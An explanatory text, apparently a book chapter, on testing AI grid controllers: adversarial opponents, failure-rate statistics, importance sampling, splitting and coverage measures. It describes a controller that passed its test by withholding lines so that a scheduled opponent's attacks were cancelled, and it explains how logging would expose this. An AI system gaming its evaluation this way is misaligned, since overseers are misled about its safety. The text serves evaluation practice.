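**Held-out scenarios** protect a team against choosing a version that scored well by luck, provided the team uses them only once. In CodaLab's *L2RPN WCCI 2020 Competition* (2020), the organisers promised to run each model "only once" on the test data. If a team changes the system after seeing the result, those scenarios become validation data and the team needs new ones. Organisers can also train the models themselves. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to predict power flows in which entrants submitted untrained models, which the organisers' system then trained and evaluated.

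New scenarios do not help if they share the old test's loophole. The final test gave the line-withholding controller new scenarios but kept the same cancelling rule. CodaLab's *L2RPN Delft 2023* (2023) says that its organisers selected the validation and test scenarios by the same rules. This makes the validation score a fair forecast of the test score, but any flaw in the rules affects both.

**Several opponents** would be more likely to expose the tactic. An opponent that attacks the remaining lines, as in Grid2Op's published code, would test the controller just when its network had less redundancy. The results for each opponent should stay separate, because an average can hide total failure against one of them. Keeping at least one opponent secret until the system is finished also helps. Opponents written by the same people may still miss the same weaknesses, for example because they share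 a list of attackable lines that leaves out most of the network.

**An opponent retrained against the finished system** can find weaknesses that nobody thought to write into a rule. Grid2Op's documentation describes an ideal opponent that would always disconnect the worst possible line for a given controller. A controller that survived it would be secure against the loss of any line the opponent is allowed to attack. Such an opponent is "really hard to find", according to the documentation, so Grid2Op uses approximations. *Robust defense against extreme grid events using dual-policy reinforcement learning agents* moves toward this ideal with an opponent that acts repeatedly against a given controller. Krame Kadurha and colleagues propose attackers that adapt their timing and targets to cause the greatest loss of supply or the highest costs.

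Like any adversarial search, a retrained opponent needs a limit on the outages it may cause. The new system and the baseline should each face an opponent trained against it for the same number of runs. If the baseline faces only a general opponent, it will look too good by comparison. After any repair, the team has to train the opponent again, because the old one learned the weaknesses of the unrepaired system.

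**Inspecting how the system passed** takes much less work and would have exposed the line-withholding tactic at once. The opponent was scheduled to make about 12,000 attacks across 764 scenarios but carried out 62. A test log should therefore record how many disturbances were scheduled, how many took place, and how long each line was out and why. Operators sometimes open a line to move power elsewhere, so time out of service is not suspicious by itself. The log should also show whether the grid could have survived another outage while the line was open.

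If many scheduled disturbances never happened, the team can rerun the completed scenarios and force those outages, choosing another line when the planned one is already out. If the system now fails a scenario it had passed, the earlier pass depended on the opponent's rule.

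## Estimating how often the system fails

A controller that legitimately passes its tests will still fail sometimes, and the people deciding whether to release it need to know how often. They can't get that rate by counting the failures found in a search. Lee and colleagues' search found near collisions in 18% of the aircraft encounters it simulated with ACAS X. A later version of ACAS X had near collisions in about 0.036% of 75 million randomly generated encounters, a rate about 500 times lower.

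A failure rate is the probability of failure in a scenario drawn from a stated distribution of operating conditions. To get one from a stress set, a team has to know how often each kind of condition occurs:

failure rate = sum over all conditions of (how often they occur × failure rate in them)

Suppose the grid assistant fails on 100 of 500 heatwave afternoons, and such heat occurs on one afternoon in 1,000. Heatwaves then contribute 0.2 × 0.001, or 2 in 10,000, to the overall failure rate. The other 999 in every 1,000 afternoons contribute an unknown amount, because the stress set doesn't include them.

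Estimating how often the system fails takes more information when the scenarios come from an adversarial search. For each scenario, the team needs the probability that it would occur in service and the probability that the search would pick it. The second probability is hard to calculate if the search bases each choice on all its earlier runs. If the failures are distinct outage sequences, the team can still add up their probabilities of occurring in service. The sum is a minimum, because the search may have missed other sequences. On the three-line grid, losing A then D has a probability of 1 in 20,000 and losing A then B has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, so the total probability of failure is at least 0.000051.

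### Random sampling and the rule of three

The simplest way to estimate the rate is to draw scenarios at random from the stated distribution and count:

estimate = failures / runs

standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) / runs)

In the grid competition's final test, the controller from Krame Kadurha and colleagues lost 19 of 208 weeks, an estimated failure rate of 9.1%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is 2.0 percentage points. The Wilson method, which works better for small counts than adding and subtracting two standard errors, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.9% to 13.8%. The controller lost 24 weeks in the validation phase, and the difference of five could easily be due to chance.

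If there are no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true failure rate is still uncertain. A team can instead work out which failure rates would make a run of no failures unlikely. With a true rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate upper bound at 95% confidence, known as the rule of three. Had the controller completed all 208 weeks, the bound would still have been 1.4%, or about one failed week in 70.

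To show that a system fails less than once in ten years, a team needs about 30 years of simulated operation without a failure. The system has to stay the same throughout, so if the developers repair it after a failure, the count starts again.

The same reasoning shows a weakness in the earlier requirement that the three-line assistant succeed on at least 995 of 1,000 simulated afternoons.

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Estimated failure rate | 95% upper bound |
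|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |

An assistant that only just passes, with five failures in 1,000 runs, could have a true failure rate of about 1%. If the team wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, it can accept at most one failure in 1,000 runs. It should fix the number of runs in advance, because the bound no longer holds if the team can keep adding runs until the result looks good.

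These calculations also assume that the runs are independent. Suppose 208 scenarios consisted of 52 weeks of weather, each with four different outage schedules. If the weather alone determined whether the controller failed, the test would provide only as much information as 52 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate after no failures would be 5.8% instead of 1.4%.

The precision of an estimated failure rate depends mainly on the number of failures observed, not the number of runs. For rare failures, the standard error as a share of the rate is about 1/√(number of failures), so a 10% standard error requires about 100 failures. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes about a million runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that a failure probability near 10⁻ʳ needs about 10ʳ⁺² runs. Wang and colleagues found 1,028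 collisions in 707 million runs, which gives a standard error of about 3%. About 69 million runs would have been enough for 10%.

If 1,000 ordinary afternoons in the heatwave example produce no failures, then by the rule of three, the failure rate on such afternoons could still be as high as 0.3%. That is 15 times the 0.02% that heatwaves contribute to the overall rate, so the team would learn more about the overall rate by running more ordinary afternoons than by enlarging the heatwave set.

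### Seventy-five million aircraft encounters

Aviation has one of the largest published comparisons of this kind. Lee and colleagues report results that MIT Lincoln Laboratory calculated for ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS. In a set of 75,173,906 simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision was 4.361 × 10⁻⁴ with TCAS and 3.627 × 10⁻⁴ with ACAS X, a reduction of 17%.

If every encounter counts equally, these rates correspond to about 32,800 near collisions with TCAS and 27,300 with ACAS X. Each rate then has a standard error of about 0.6% of its value. The difference between the rates is more than 20 times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it.

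About 1.2 million encounters per system would have given an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. A much larger set is still useful for comparing the systems in particular conditions. Validation studies typically divide their encounters by altitude and by whether both aircraft carry a system, according to *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), a paper from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. A subset of 100,000 encounters with the same rates would contain about 44 near collisions with TCAS and 36 with ACAS X, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

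The rates are per encounter, and the simulated encounters are much closer than most real ones. The rate per flight hour is the rate per encounter multiplied by how often such encounters happen per flight hour. If they happened once every 100,000 flight hours, the ACAS X rate would be about 3.6 near collisions per billion flight hours. If that frequency were wrong by a factor of two, the result would be too, and simulating more encounters would not reduce the error.

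### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator, then corrects for having done so. The team draws scenarios from an altered distribution, the proposal, and gives each one a weight:

weight = probability under real conditions / probability under the proposal

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of the failed runs / number of runs

Off-policy evaluation uses the same kind of weight to correct for a difference in decisions. Here it corrects for a difference in disturbances.

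On the three-line grid, A has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on an afternoon, and D then has a 1 in 200 chance. Suppose the team makes A fail in half of the runs, and D in one fifth of those. One run in ten now loses both lines, and each of these failures has a weight of

(1/100 × 1/200) / (1/2 × 1/5) = 0.0005

If 104 of 1,000 runs fail in this way, the estimate is 104 × 0.0005 / 1,000, or 0.000052, compared with a true value of 0.00005. The standard error is about 9.5% of the true value, and plain sampling would need about 2.2 million runs to match it.

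This proposal leaves B's chance of failing once A is out at 1 in 10,000. Losing A and then B therefore occurs in one run in 20,000, and 1,000 runs have only a 5% chance of including it. Missing this sequence hardly changes the estimated failure rate, but the sequence blacks out the whole city and accounts for 30% of the true average loss of 0.00355 MW per afternoon. In 95% of such tests, the team's estimate would omit that 30% without any warning. In most of the others, the sequence would appear in a single run with a weight of 0.02, which would raise the estimated loss to nearly seven times the true value.

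*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. A proposal can produce many more failures than plain sampling and still give a worse estimate, because the failures it rarely samples have enormous weights when they do appear. A few large weights are therefore a warning sign, but their absence doesn't show that the estimate is sound, since those failures may not have come up yet.

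A common safeguard is to draw a share of the scenarios from the real distribution. Yang and colleagues draw one fifth of theirs this way. Every scenario is then at least one fifth as likely to be drawn as it is to occur in reality, so no weight can exceed 5. This prevents a single run from dominating the estimate, although the sample can still miss very rare failures.

The usual confidence interval is calculated from the weights in the sample, so it is too narrow when the sample is missing a large weight. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a finite-sample guarantee: after a given number of runs, its error stays within a stated limit with a stated probability. Such guarantees generally require some limit on the weights, which a team can only justify if it knows something about the failures it has not seen.

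### Splitting

Splitting divides the path to failure into stages without changing the probabilities. A team needs a measure of how close each run is to failing, such as the loading of the most heavily loaded line, and a series of levels of that measure that end in failure. It might run 3,600 scenarios, of which 360 reach the first level. It then copies those 360 runs from the moment each reached that level until it has 3,600 again, gives the copies new random disturbances, and counts how many reach the next level.

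failure rate = share reaching level 1 × share of those reaching level 2 × … × share of those that fail

If one in ten of the runs that enter each of four successive stages passes it, the failure rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. In the ideal case, 14,400 runs give a standard error of 10% of the estimate, and plain sampling needs a million runs to match that. The real gain is smaller because copies of the same run resemble one another.

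*Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (2020) points out that splitting avoids the need to find a good proposal distribution, which is difficult. Choosing the levels becomes the difficult part instead. Kim, Bucklew and Dobson (2013), in *Splitting Method for Speedy Simulation of Cascading Blackouts*, applied splitting to blackouts, which suit it well because each wave of outages makes the next one more likely.

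Splitting works badly for failures that come without warning. With A out and D connected, lines B and C stay within their limits until B trips. If the levels depend on line loading, the algorithm copies the runs with the highest loading and drops the others, so it may drop the run in which B was about to trip. A team could add the number of lines out of service to its measure, but only if it had thought of this kind of failure beforehand.

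### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method, which testers also use to search for failures, can find a good proposal automatically:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal, starting with one close to the real distribution.
2. Keep the runs that came closest to failure, perhaps the nearest 10%.
3. Fit a new proposal to those runs, using their weights.
4. Repeat until enough runs fail, then draw a fresh batch and calculate the failure rate with the usual weights.

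An estimate of the failure rate can also start from a likely failure found by a search. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes proposal distributions built around instantons, the most probable failures, and notes that the efficiency gain depends on choosing a suitable family of distributions.

The usual choice is a single bell curve, which tends to settle on one type of failure. Suppose a grid fails when demand in one town is more than 4 standard deviations above average or more than 4.1 below it. Unusually low demand can overload a line too, as in the earlier example of two towns. High-demand failures are slightly more likely, so the method will probably move its bell curve towards them. It would then estimate a failure rate of about 3.2 in 100,000, with a narrow interval, when the true rate is 5.2. If the curve is centred 4 standard deviations above average, a run that fails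 on the low side would have a weight of about 40 billion, but the method would almost never draw one.

A proposal distribution that combines several bell curves can cover several types of failure at once. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts such a mixture and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Its advantage over two other methods grew as failures became rarer and the number of uncertain inputs increased. The tests used numerical problems whose answers researchers can check. On a real network, a team would not know how many types of failure the mixture should cover.

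### Measured speed-ups

A speed-up should be measured by comparing how many runs two methods need for the same precision. *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2016) made this comparison for cascading blackouts. They multiplied each component's chance of failing at every stage of a cascade by a fixed factor, such as 1.5, which makes a cascade of 20 outages about 3,300 times as likely.

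On a standard 300-bus test grid, 2,000 importance sampling runs and 50,000 plain runs gave almost the same probabilities for blackouts of up to 1,000 MW. The plain runs produced no larger blackouts, but importance sampling found some of up to 1,400 MW, with estimated probabilities near 10⁻⁸.

Guo and colleagues then used a model of a real 1,122-bus provincial grid in China. The table gives the variance of the estimated blackout probability (the square of its standard error) with 2,000 runs per method. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

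| Supply lost | Variance, plain sampling (× 10⁻⁷) | Variance, importance sampling (× 10⁻⁷) | Plain runs needed to match 2,000 importance-sampled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 MW | 5.6 | 7.8 | 1,400 |
| Over 2,000 MW | 0.56 | 0.41 | 2,700 |
| Over 3,000 MW | 0.096 | 0.0048 | 40,000 |
| Over 4,000 MW | No blackouts found | 0.0043 | Unknown |

The speed-up over plain sampling ranges from a factor of about 20 for blackouts above 3,000 MW to slightly below 1 for those above 1,000 MW. The factor of 20 is rough, because the variance for plain sampling implies that a blackout above 3,000 MW occurs about twice in 100,000 runs, so few of the batches can have contained one.

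Multiplying the outage probabilities by a larger factor makes rarer events easier to find but makes estimates for common ones less precise. When Guo and colleagues doubled the probabilities on the 300-bus grid, they found blackouts above 2,000 MW, but their estimates for losses below 600 MW were less precise than with plain sampling. They put the probability of the largest blackouts near 10⁻¹⁶. That figure is not a reliable estimate for a real grid, because the chance that the simplified model leaves out something important is far greater.

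Accelerated testing of automated vehicles has produced much larger figures. In 2016, Zhao and colleagues simulated human drivers cutting in ahead of an automated car, and used the cross-entropy method to make the manoeuvres riskier. They reported speed-ups of 2,000 to 20,000 times, making 1,000 accelerated miles equivalent to 2 to 20 million ordinary ones. The figures apply to one manoeuvre and a simple model of the car. The comparison is in miles, so part of the gain probably comes from skipping uneventful driving. A grid simulation that starts at the moment of an outage also skips uneventful operation.

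Some large ratios are not speed-ups in this sense. For one direction of approach, the diffusion generator from Wang and colleagues produced collisions about 145,000 times as often as random simulation. Estimating the collision rate would also require the probability that the generator produces each scenario, which is hard to calculate for a diffusion model. The ratio therefore measures how quickly the generator finds failures, and it excludes the runs used in training.

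None of these studies tested an AI system operating a power grid. A speed-up measured on a grid without such a system may not carry over to a grid that has one, because the system's decisions can change which outages are dangerous.

### Error in the assumed conditions

More runs reduce sampling error but don't correct a wrong distribution of conditions. Suppose the storm from the earlier example, which raises B's chance of failing after A to 1 in 50, causes one in ten of A's failures. The overall failure rate would be about 40% higher than the team calculated, and the average loss nearly seven times as high.

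The ACAS X results show how much the assumed conditions can matter. Lee and colleagues list near-collision rates for three sets of encounters:

| Encounter set | Encounters | TCAS, near collisions per 10,000 | ACAS X, near collisions per 10,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM, from US radar data | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

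The failure rate for ACAS X varies more than a hundredfold between the three sets, although sampling error is at most a few percent in each. ACAS X does better than TCAS in all three, so the claim that it is safer is much better supported than any single estimate of its failure rate.

Pilot behaviour is another uncertain condition. Validation studies have mostly assumed that pilots follow every instruction after a standard delay, then made a simple correction for those who don't:

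P = R × P(both crews respond) + (1 − R) × P(one crew does not respond)

where P is the near-collision probability and R is the response rate. Suppose near collisions occur in 3.6 of 10,000 encounters when both crews respond and in 20 of 10,000 when one does not. With a response rate of 90%, the overall figure is 5.2. With 62%, it is 9.8.

Both response rates are plausible. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* cites a study of 80,955 encounters around large US airports, in which pilots followed 62% of instructions to climb or descend. A survey of 3,800 pilots suggests they follow about 89% of all instructions. In European radar data, pilots ignored or moved against 27% of initial climb or descend instructions, and many others responded too weakly. The formula also leaves out late responses and encounters in which neither crew responds.

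The Dutch study replaced these assumptions with random variation in sensor errors and pilot responses. The conventional estimates were often too low, and the gap was consistently larger for ACAS X than for TCAS, so the older method may have biased the comparison in favour of ACAS X. Pilots who did not respond added far more to the risk than the difference between the two systems did. The study used synthetic encounters and a development version of ACAS X, but its ranking of the uncertainties is useful for other networks. A grid company could spend months refining its estimate of the failure rate of an assistant's advice when the larger unknown is how often operators follow that advice in time.

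A team can partly deal with this by reporting the failure rate for several plausible distributions. If it has saved each scenario's probability under the proposal, it can recalculate the weights with the new real-world probabilities and add them up again without rerunning anything. This works only for failures that the sample already contains. Reweighting the 1,000 runs that never lost B after A can't show what a storm would do, so the team would have to make that sequence more common in the proposal and sample again.

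## Measuring coverage

To decide what to sample next, a team has to know what its tests have left out. Coverage is the usual measure:

coverage = items tested / items on the list

The items can be weather conditions, outages or anything else someone chooses to list, and the percentage depends heavily on that choice. Suppose a team uses the 118-bus benchmark to test a controller against outages on 20 of the 22 lines that the benchmark's opponent can attack. Coverage is 91% if the list contains only those 22 lines, but 11% if it contains all 186 lines in the network.

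Much of the published work on coverage concerns self-driving cars, and even there nobody has settled how much coverage is enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that practitioners had no established method for deciding when they had covered enough scenarios.

### What a team can count

| Kind of coverage | What is on the list | What 100% could still miss |
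|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Ranges of demand, wind, temperature and so on | Differences within a range |
| Contingencies | Sets of lines or other equipment that fail together | Larger sets, and the timing and order of failures |
| Combinations of factors | Pairs or triples of settings, such as high demand with line A out | Larger combinations, and settings nobody included |
| States reached | Ranges of line loading or voltage that occur during the runs | States outside those ranges |
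| Failure types found | Groups of similar failures | Types that nobody has found |

Dividing conditions into ranges assumes that the system behaves the same way throughout each range. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, call this a uniformity hypothesis. The assistant in the earlier severity sweep violates this assumption. If the team defines "high demand" as 1,100 to 1,250 megawatts (MW), a single test at 1,150 MW counts as covering the range, and the assistant passes it even though it blacks out most of the city at 1,200 MW.

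*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes state coverage measures for reinforcement learning that divide each variable into equal intervals and count how many the tests reach. One proposal sets the limits of those intervals from the states that the controller met in training, so a team could reach 100% coverage without testing any harsher state. The number of items to cover also grows quickly. With ten intervals of loading for each of 186 lines, there are 1,860 intervals for single lines and about 1.7 million combinations for pairs of lines.

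*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) rejects the number of failures found as a measure of coverage because the total number is unknown. Researchers can still compare how varied two sets of failures are. *SimFusion* (2026), on automated driving, does this partly with entropy, which measures how evenly failures are spread over groups. Entropy is at its maximum if 100 failures fall into four groups of 25, but only 12% of the maximum if 97 are in one group and the other three have one each. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), two methods each found an average of 13 failures in one task, but one method's failures involved more varied behaviour.

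### Counting outages on 186 lines

The table shows the number of possible contingencies. It assumes that the team can do 10,000 runs for each number of lines out and never repeats a set of lines.

| Lines out | Possible sets | Share covered by 10,000 runs | Sets the opponent can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 | 100% | 22 |
| 2 | 17,205 | 58% | 156 |
| 3 | 1,055,240 | 0.95% | 360 |

If the team drew its pairs at random, repeats would reduce the 58% to about 44%.

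The last column is small because the opponent can attack only 6, 10 and 6 lines in its three regions, and only one per region at a time. That leaves 6 × 10 + 6 × 6 + 10 × 6 = 156 pairs of lines in different regions. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes a 118-bus test environment that also limits the opponent to one line per area. Neither opponent can directly disconnect two neighbouring lines in one area, as a storm might, though both lines could still be out if an overload or planned maintenance removed the second.

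These counts leave out timing. A benchmark week has 2,016 steps, so a single outage can begin in 186 × 2,016 = 374,976 ways, and two outages with separate starting times can begin in about 70 billion. Each could also happen in different weather. The 2021 review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* concludes that full coverage of a scenario space is practically impossible, and that is clearly true here too.

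Most of the possible sets are harmless, which makes a coverage percentage hard to interpret. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues, 2019) reports a search for pairs of outages that cause large blackouts on two grid models, without an AI operator. The search found 540 among 4,191,960 possible pairs on a model of the Polish grid, and 564 among about 81 million on the western US model described earlier. Ten thousand random pairs on the Polish grid would include only one or two dangerous ones. A team that tested 99% of the Polish pairs, chosen at random, would still miss about five dangerous ones.

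How many simultaneous outages to test depends on whether they share causes. Clarfeld and colleagues estimated the risk from each set of outages by multiplying its probability by the supply that would be lost. With independent outages, triples accounted for less than 1% of the combined risk from pairs and triples on the Polish grid, and for 3% to 5% on the western US model. When they assumed that nearby lines tend to fail together, the strongest correlation they tried raised the share to about 9% on the Polish grid and to between 16% and 24% on the US model. The correlations and the positions of the Polish lines are assumptions, so the exact shares matter less than the increase. A team that expects storms or earthquakes has a stronger reason to test triples.

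### Covering every pair of settings

Combinatorial testing, also called t-way testing, requires every combination of any t settings to appear in at least one test. With t = 2, it covers every pair. Suppose the team testing the three-line assistant chooses four factors with three settings each. There are 81 complete combinations, but nine tests cover every pair:

| Test | Demand | Wind | Line out | Meter readings |
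|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Calm | None | Correct |
| 2 | Low | Moderate | A | Late |
| 3 | Low | Strong | D | Missing |
| 4 | Normal | Calm | A | Missing |
| 5 | Normal | Moderate | D | Correct |
| 6 | Normal | Strong | None | Late |
| 7 | High | Calm | D | Late |
| 8 | High | Moderate | None | Missing |
| 9 | High | Strong | A | Correct |

Each test contains six pairs, so the nine tests cover all 54 possible pairs exactly once. Covering all 108 triples takes 27 tests. Pairwise testing saves more tests as the number of factors grows. Thirteen factors with three settings each have about 1.6 million complete combinations, but 15 tests can cover every pair.

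Tests that cover every pair of settings can still miss a failure that depends on three. Suppose the assistant fails only when demand is high, line A is out and the readings arrive late. Tests 2, 7 and 9 each contain two of these settings, but no test contains all three.

The method also doesn't account for settings that are missing from the table. "Line out" has no entry for losing both A and D, so even all 81 combinations would miss the weakness the adversarial search found. Temperature isn't a factor, so no test would show what happens when heat lowers the line limits.

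*WM-Cov* (2026), a method for driving simulators, combines two kinds of coverage in one score:

score = α × (weighted average coverage of single factors) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

With α = 0.5, a test set that includes every setting but only 40% of the pairs scores 70%. A team should report setting coverage and pair coverage separately, because the combined score could hide the untested pairs.

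### When new failure types stop appearing

A team can also decide when to stop testing by tracking how often the tests still reveal something new. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The rare species that the survey did find give the best evidence about those it missed.

Suppose a team runs 1,000 randomly drawn afternoons and the assistant fails on 54 of them. Engineers sort the failures into nine types. Three common types account for 46 failures, two types occurred twice each, and four types occurred once. The Good-Turing estimate is

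chance that the next afternoon shows a new type ≈ types seen once / afternoons = 4/1,000 = 0.4%

This is a probability, not a number of types. Chao's method, also from ecology, gives a rough minimum for the number:

total types ≥ types seen + (types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice) = 9 + 16/4 = 13

So at least four types are probably still missing, and the team can expect the next new one after about 250 more afternoons.

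Both estimates assume that the afternoons are independent draws from the same distribution of conditions and that nobody changes the assistant during the test. They also depend on how the engineers sort the failures. If they labelled all 54 "overload", no type would have occurred just once, and the Good-Turing estimate would be zero. If they treated every failure as its own type, the estimate would be 5.4%, the assistant's overall failure rate. The team should therefore write down its sorting rules before the first run. Even a zero estimate doesn't rule out very rare types of failure.

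The formula can overstate the risk when one run reveals several new things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example from software testing, where the items are pieces of code. A single run enters a rarely used part of the program, and the number of items seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimated probability rises to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The paper instead counts the runs that contain at least one item seen only once, which gives 3 in 100. On real programs, this reduced the typical error to about a fifth. If the assistant's four rare failure types had all occurred during one cascading blackout, the same method would give 1 in 1,000 instead of 4 in 1,000.

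#### Why adaptive searches break the estimate

An adversarial search uses earlier results to choose later scenarios, so it doesn't draw from a fixed distribution. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) studied software tests that adapt in a similar way in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, and found that the usual estimators substantially understate the chance of finding a new error. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls to an acceptable level might need to run the test orders of magnitude longer before the actual chance falls that low.

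Power-grid researchers have had a related problem estimating how many dangerous outage sets exist. An early study estimated this number from how often the Random Chemistry search returned new sets, but it assumed that the search was equally likely to find each set, which later proved false. Clarfeld and colleagues instead used Chao's method for a lower limit. For an upper limit, they took the pair of lines that appeared most often in dangerous triples and tested it with every possible third line to learn what share of the dangerous triples containing that pair the search had found. They then applied this share to all dangerous triples, which should overestimate the total because the search finds a smaller share of the triples containing common pairs than of those containing rare ones. The two limits put the number of dangerous triples in the western US model between 200,000 and 290,000.

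Watching for new discoveries worked as a way to measure coverage of pairs. On the Polish grid, the search had found all 540 dangerous pairs by the time it had returned 5,090 pairs, including repeats. An exhaustive check confirmed that none were missing. Few teams will be able to check an AI system this way, since its failures also depend on timing and weather.

#### Rules for stopping

*Statistical Learning For DC Optimal Power Flow* (2018) gives a rule, with a statistical guarantee, for judging how much random sampling has missed. The rule tracks patterns in the cheapest way to run a grid, such as which lines and generators are at their limits. If unseen patterns have a total probability above some level ε, the share of recent samples with a new pattern is unlikely to fall below ε/2. To conclude that unseen patterns make up less than 1% of cases, a team would need that share to fall below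 0.5% over a long enough run of samples. *Learning for Constrained Optimization* (2018) applied the idea to standard test grids and found that only a small number of patterns mattered. An AI system may fail in many more ways than an optimisation program has patterns, so the rule could take much longer to satisfy.

A simpler rule is to stop testing when the rate of discovery falls below a minimum. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) gives the example of stopping when a test reaches fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. This avoids wasting computing time but does not by itself limit the remaining risk. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) still describe when to stop as an open problem. They plan to check a proposal that estimates from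 adaptive tests become reliable once the number of items seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Studies that compare coverage with faults found in AI for power grids, railways or water networks are hard to find. The closest evidence includes tests of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) re-examined a testing method that favours runs unlike earlier ones. They compared it with random testing and with the same method without this coverage guidance on seven control tasks, running 5,000 tests with each method.

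The version without coverage guidance found at least as many failures as the guided version in every task, including 175% more with ACAS Xu and 33% more in a driving simulator. Other guidance settings did not change the conclusion. With the original developers' code, guidance helped in the driving task, so the result there depends on the implementation. Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven tasks, but random testing seemed to find a wider variety of failures in two tasks, one of them driving. The study is strong evidence against this particular form of guidance, but it didn't test coverage of outages or weather.

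Hawkins and Alexander compared random tests with tests chosen to fill gaps in a list of situations. They simulated a simple self-driving car and described each map by three distances, such as the distance from start to target. Each distance had six levels, which gave 216 possible situations. They planted seven faults in the car's software.

| Result, with equal computing time | Coverage-guided tests | Random tests |
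|---|---|---|
| Situations covered | About 80% | 36% |
| Planted faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Average faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

More than doubling coverage did not change the number of faults found. In a further experiment, differences in coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault. But the test was too easy to settle whether coverage helps find faults, because Hawkins and Alexander had chosen faults that were easy to trigger, and about a third of runs had an accident even with no planted fault. For the two faults that appear only when the car overtakes, the share of runs that revealed each fault was about 16 percentage points higher with coverage-guided tests. This suggests that coverage may help more with faults that need unusual conditions.

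Measures of the software's internal activity have done no better. In *DriveFuzz* (2022), tests of a self-driving program stopped reaching new code at about 32% coverage, yet the car kept behaving in new ways, including crashing and speeding. Much of the unreached code ran displays or unused features. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared faults with several measures of neural-network coverage in 210 configurations, and its results added to earlier doubts about using such measures to guide tests.

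Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If no test combines late readings with high demand, the team knows what to test next, but testing every pair of conditions doesn't show that few faults remain. A useful experiment for grids would plant faults in a working assistant, each triggered only when two or three conditions occur together, then check whether test sets with higher coverage find more of them than test sets of the same size with lower coverage.

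### What each method covers

| Method | What it covers well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic stress tests | Chosen ranges and combinations, including conditions harsher than any on record | Variables that nobody thought to change |
| Counterfactual simulation | Real combinations of conditions, including some that nobody would have thought to list | Events that have not happened yet, and ordinary days if the team replays only failures |
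| Adversarial search | Rare sequences of disturbances close to failure | Disturbances outside its model, and areas that looked safe early in the search |

A team can find gaps in the three methods' combined coverage by describing every run with the same factors and looking for combinations that no method has tried. Adding the methods' coverage percentages would be meaningless if each used a different list. The team should count what happened in each run rather than what the test plan called for, because a system such as the line-withholding controller may avoid most of the planned disturbances.

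### Conditions that nobody listed

Past disasters suggest that a list of familiar problems can miss ways they combine. Clarfeld and Eppstein trace the blackout of 14 August 2003 in the United States and Canada to a computer fault and badly managed trees near power lines in Ohio. The computer fault had disabled a utility's alarms, so its operators did not realise how serious the line failures were. A list of outages would have included those lines, but probably not their failure while the alarms were disabled.

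In 2013, attackers shot 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. A team could test every combination of up to three failures and still miss an event like this. A list of scenarios organised by cause could cover it with a single entry, "loss of a whole substation".

In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after a controller told one crew to descend while the crew's collision-avoidance system told them to climb. They followed the controller, but the other aircraft was also descending, as its system had instructed. Tests that assume pilots always obey the system, as the ACAS X search did, would leave out this conflict. These three cases are famous, so they don't show how often unlisted conditions cause accidents.

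Who lists the situations to test also matters. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 papers and found that the most common measure was the share of written requirements that the tests check. Hawkins and Alexander point out that such tests can miss whatever the requirements leave out. If no requirement mentions overtaking an unusually wide vehicle, nobody will write a test for it. They expect analysts who list situations independently to make different mistakes from the developers. For a grid assistant, those analysts could include control-room staff and maintenance crews.

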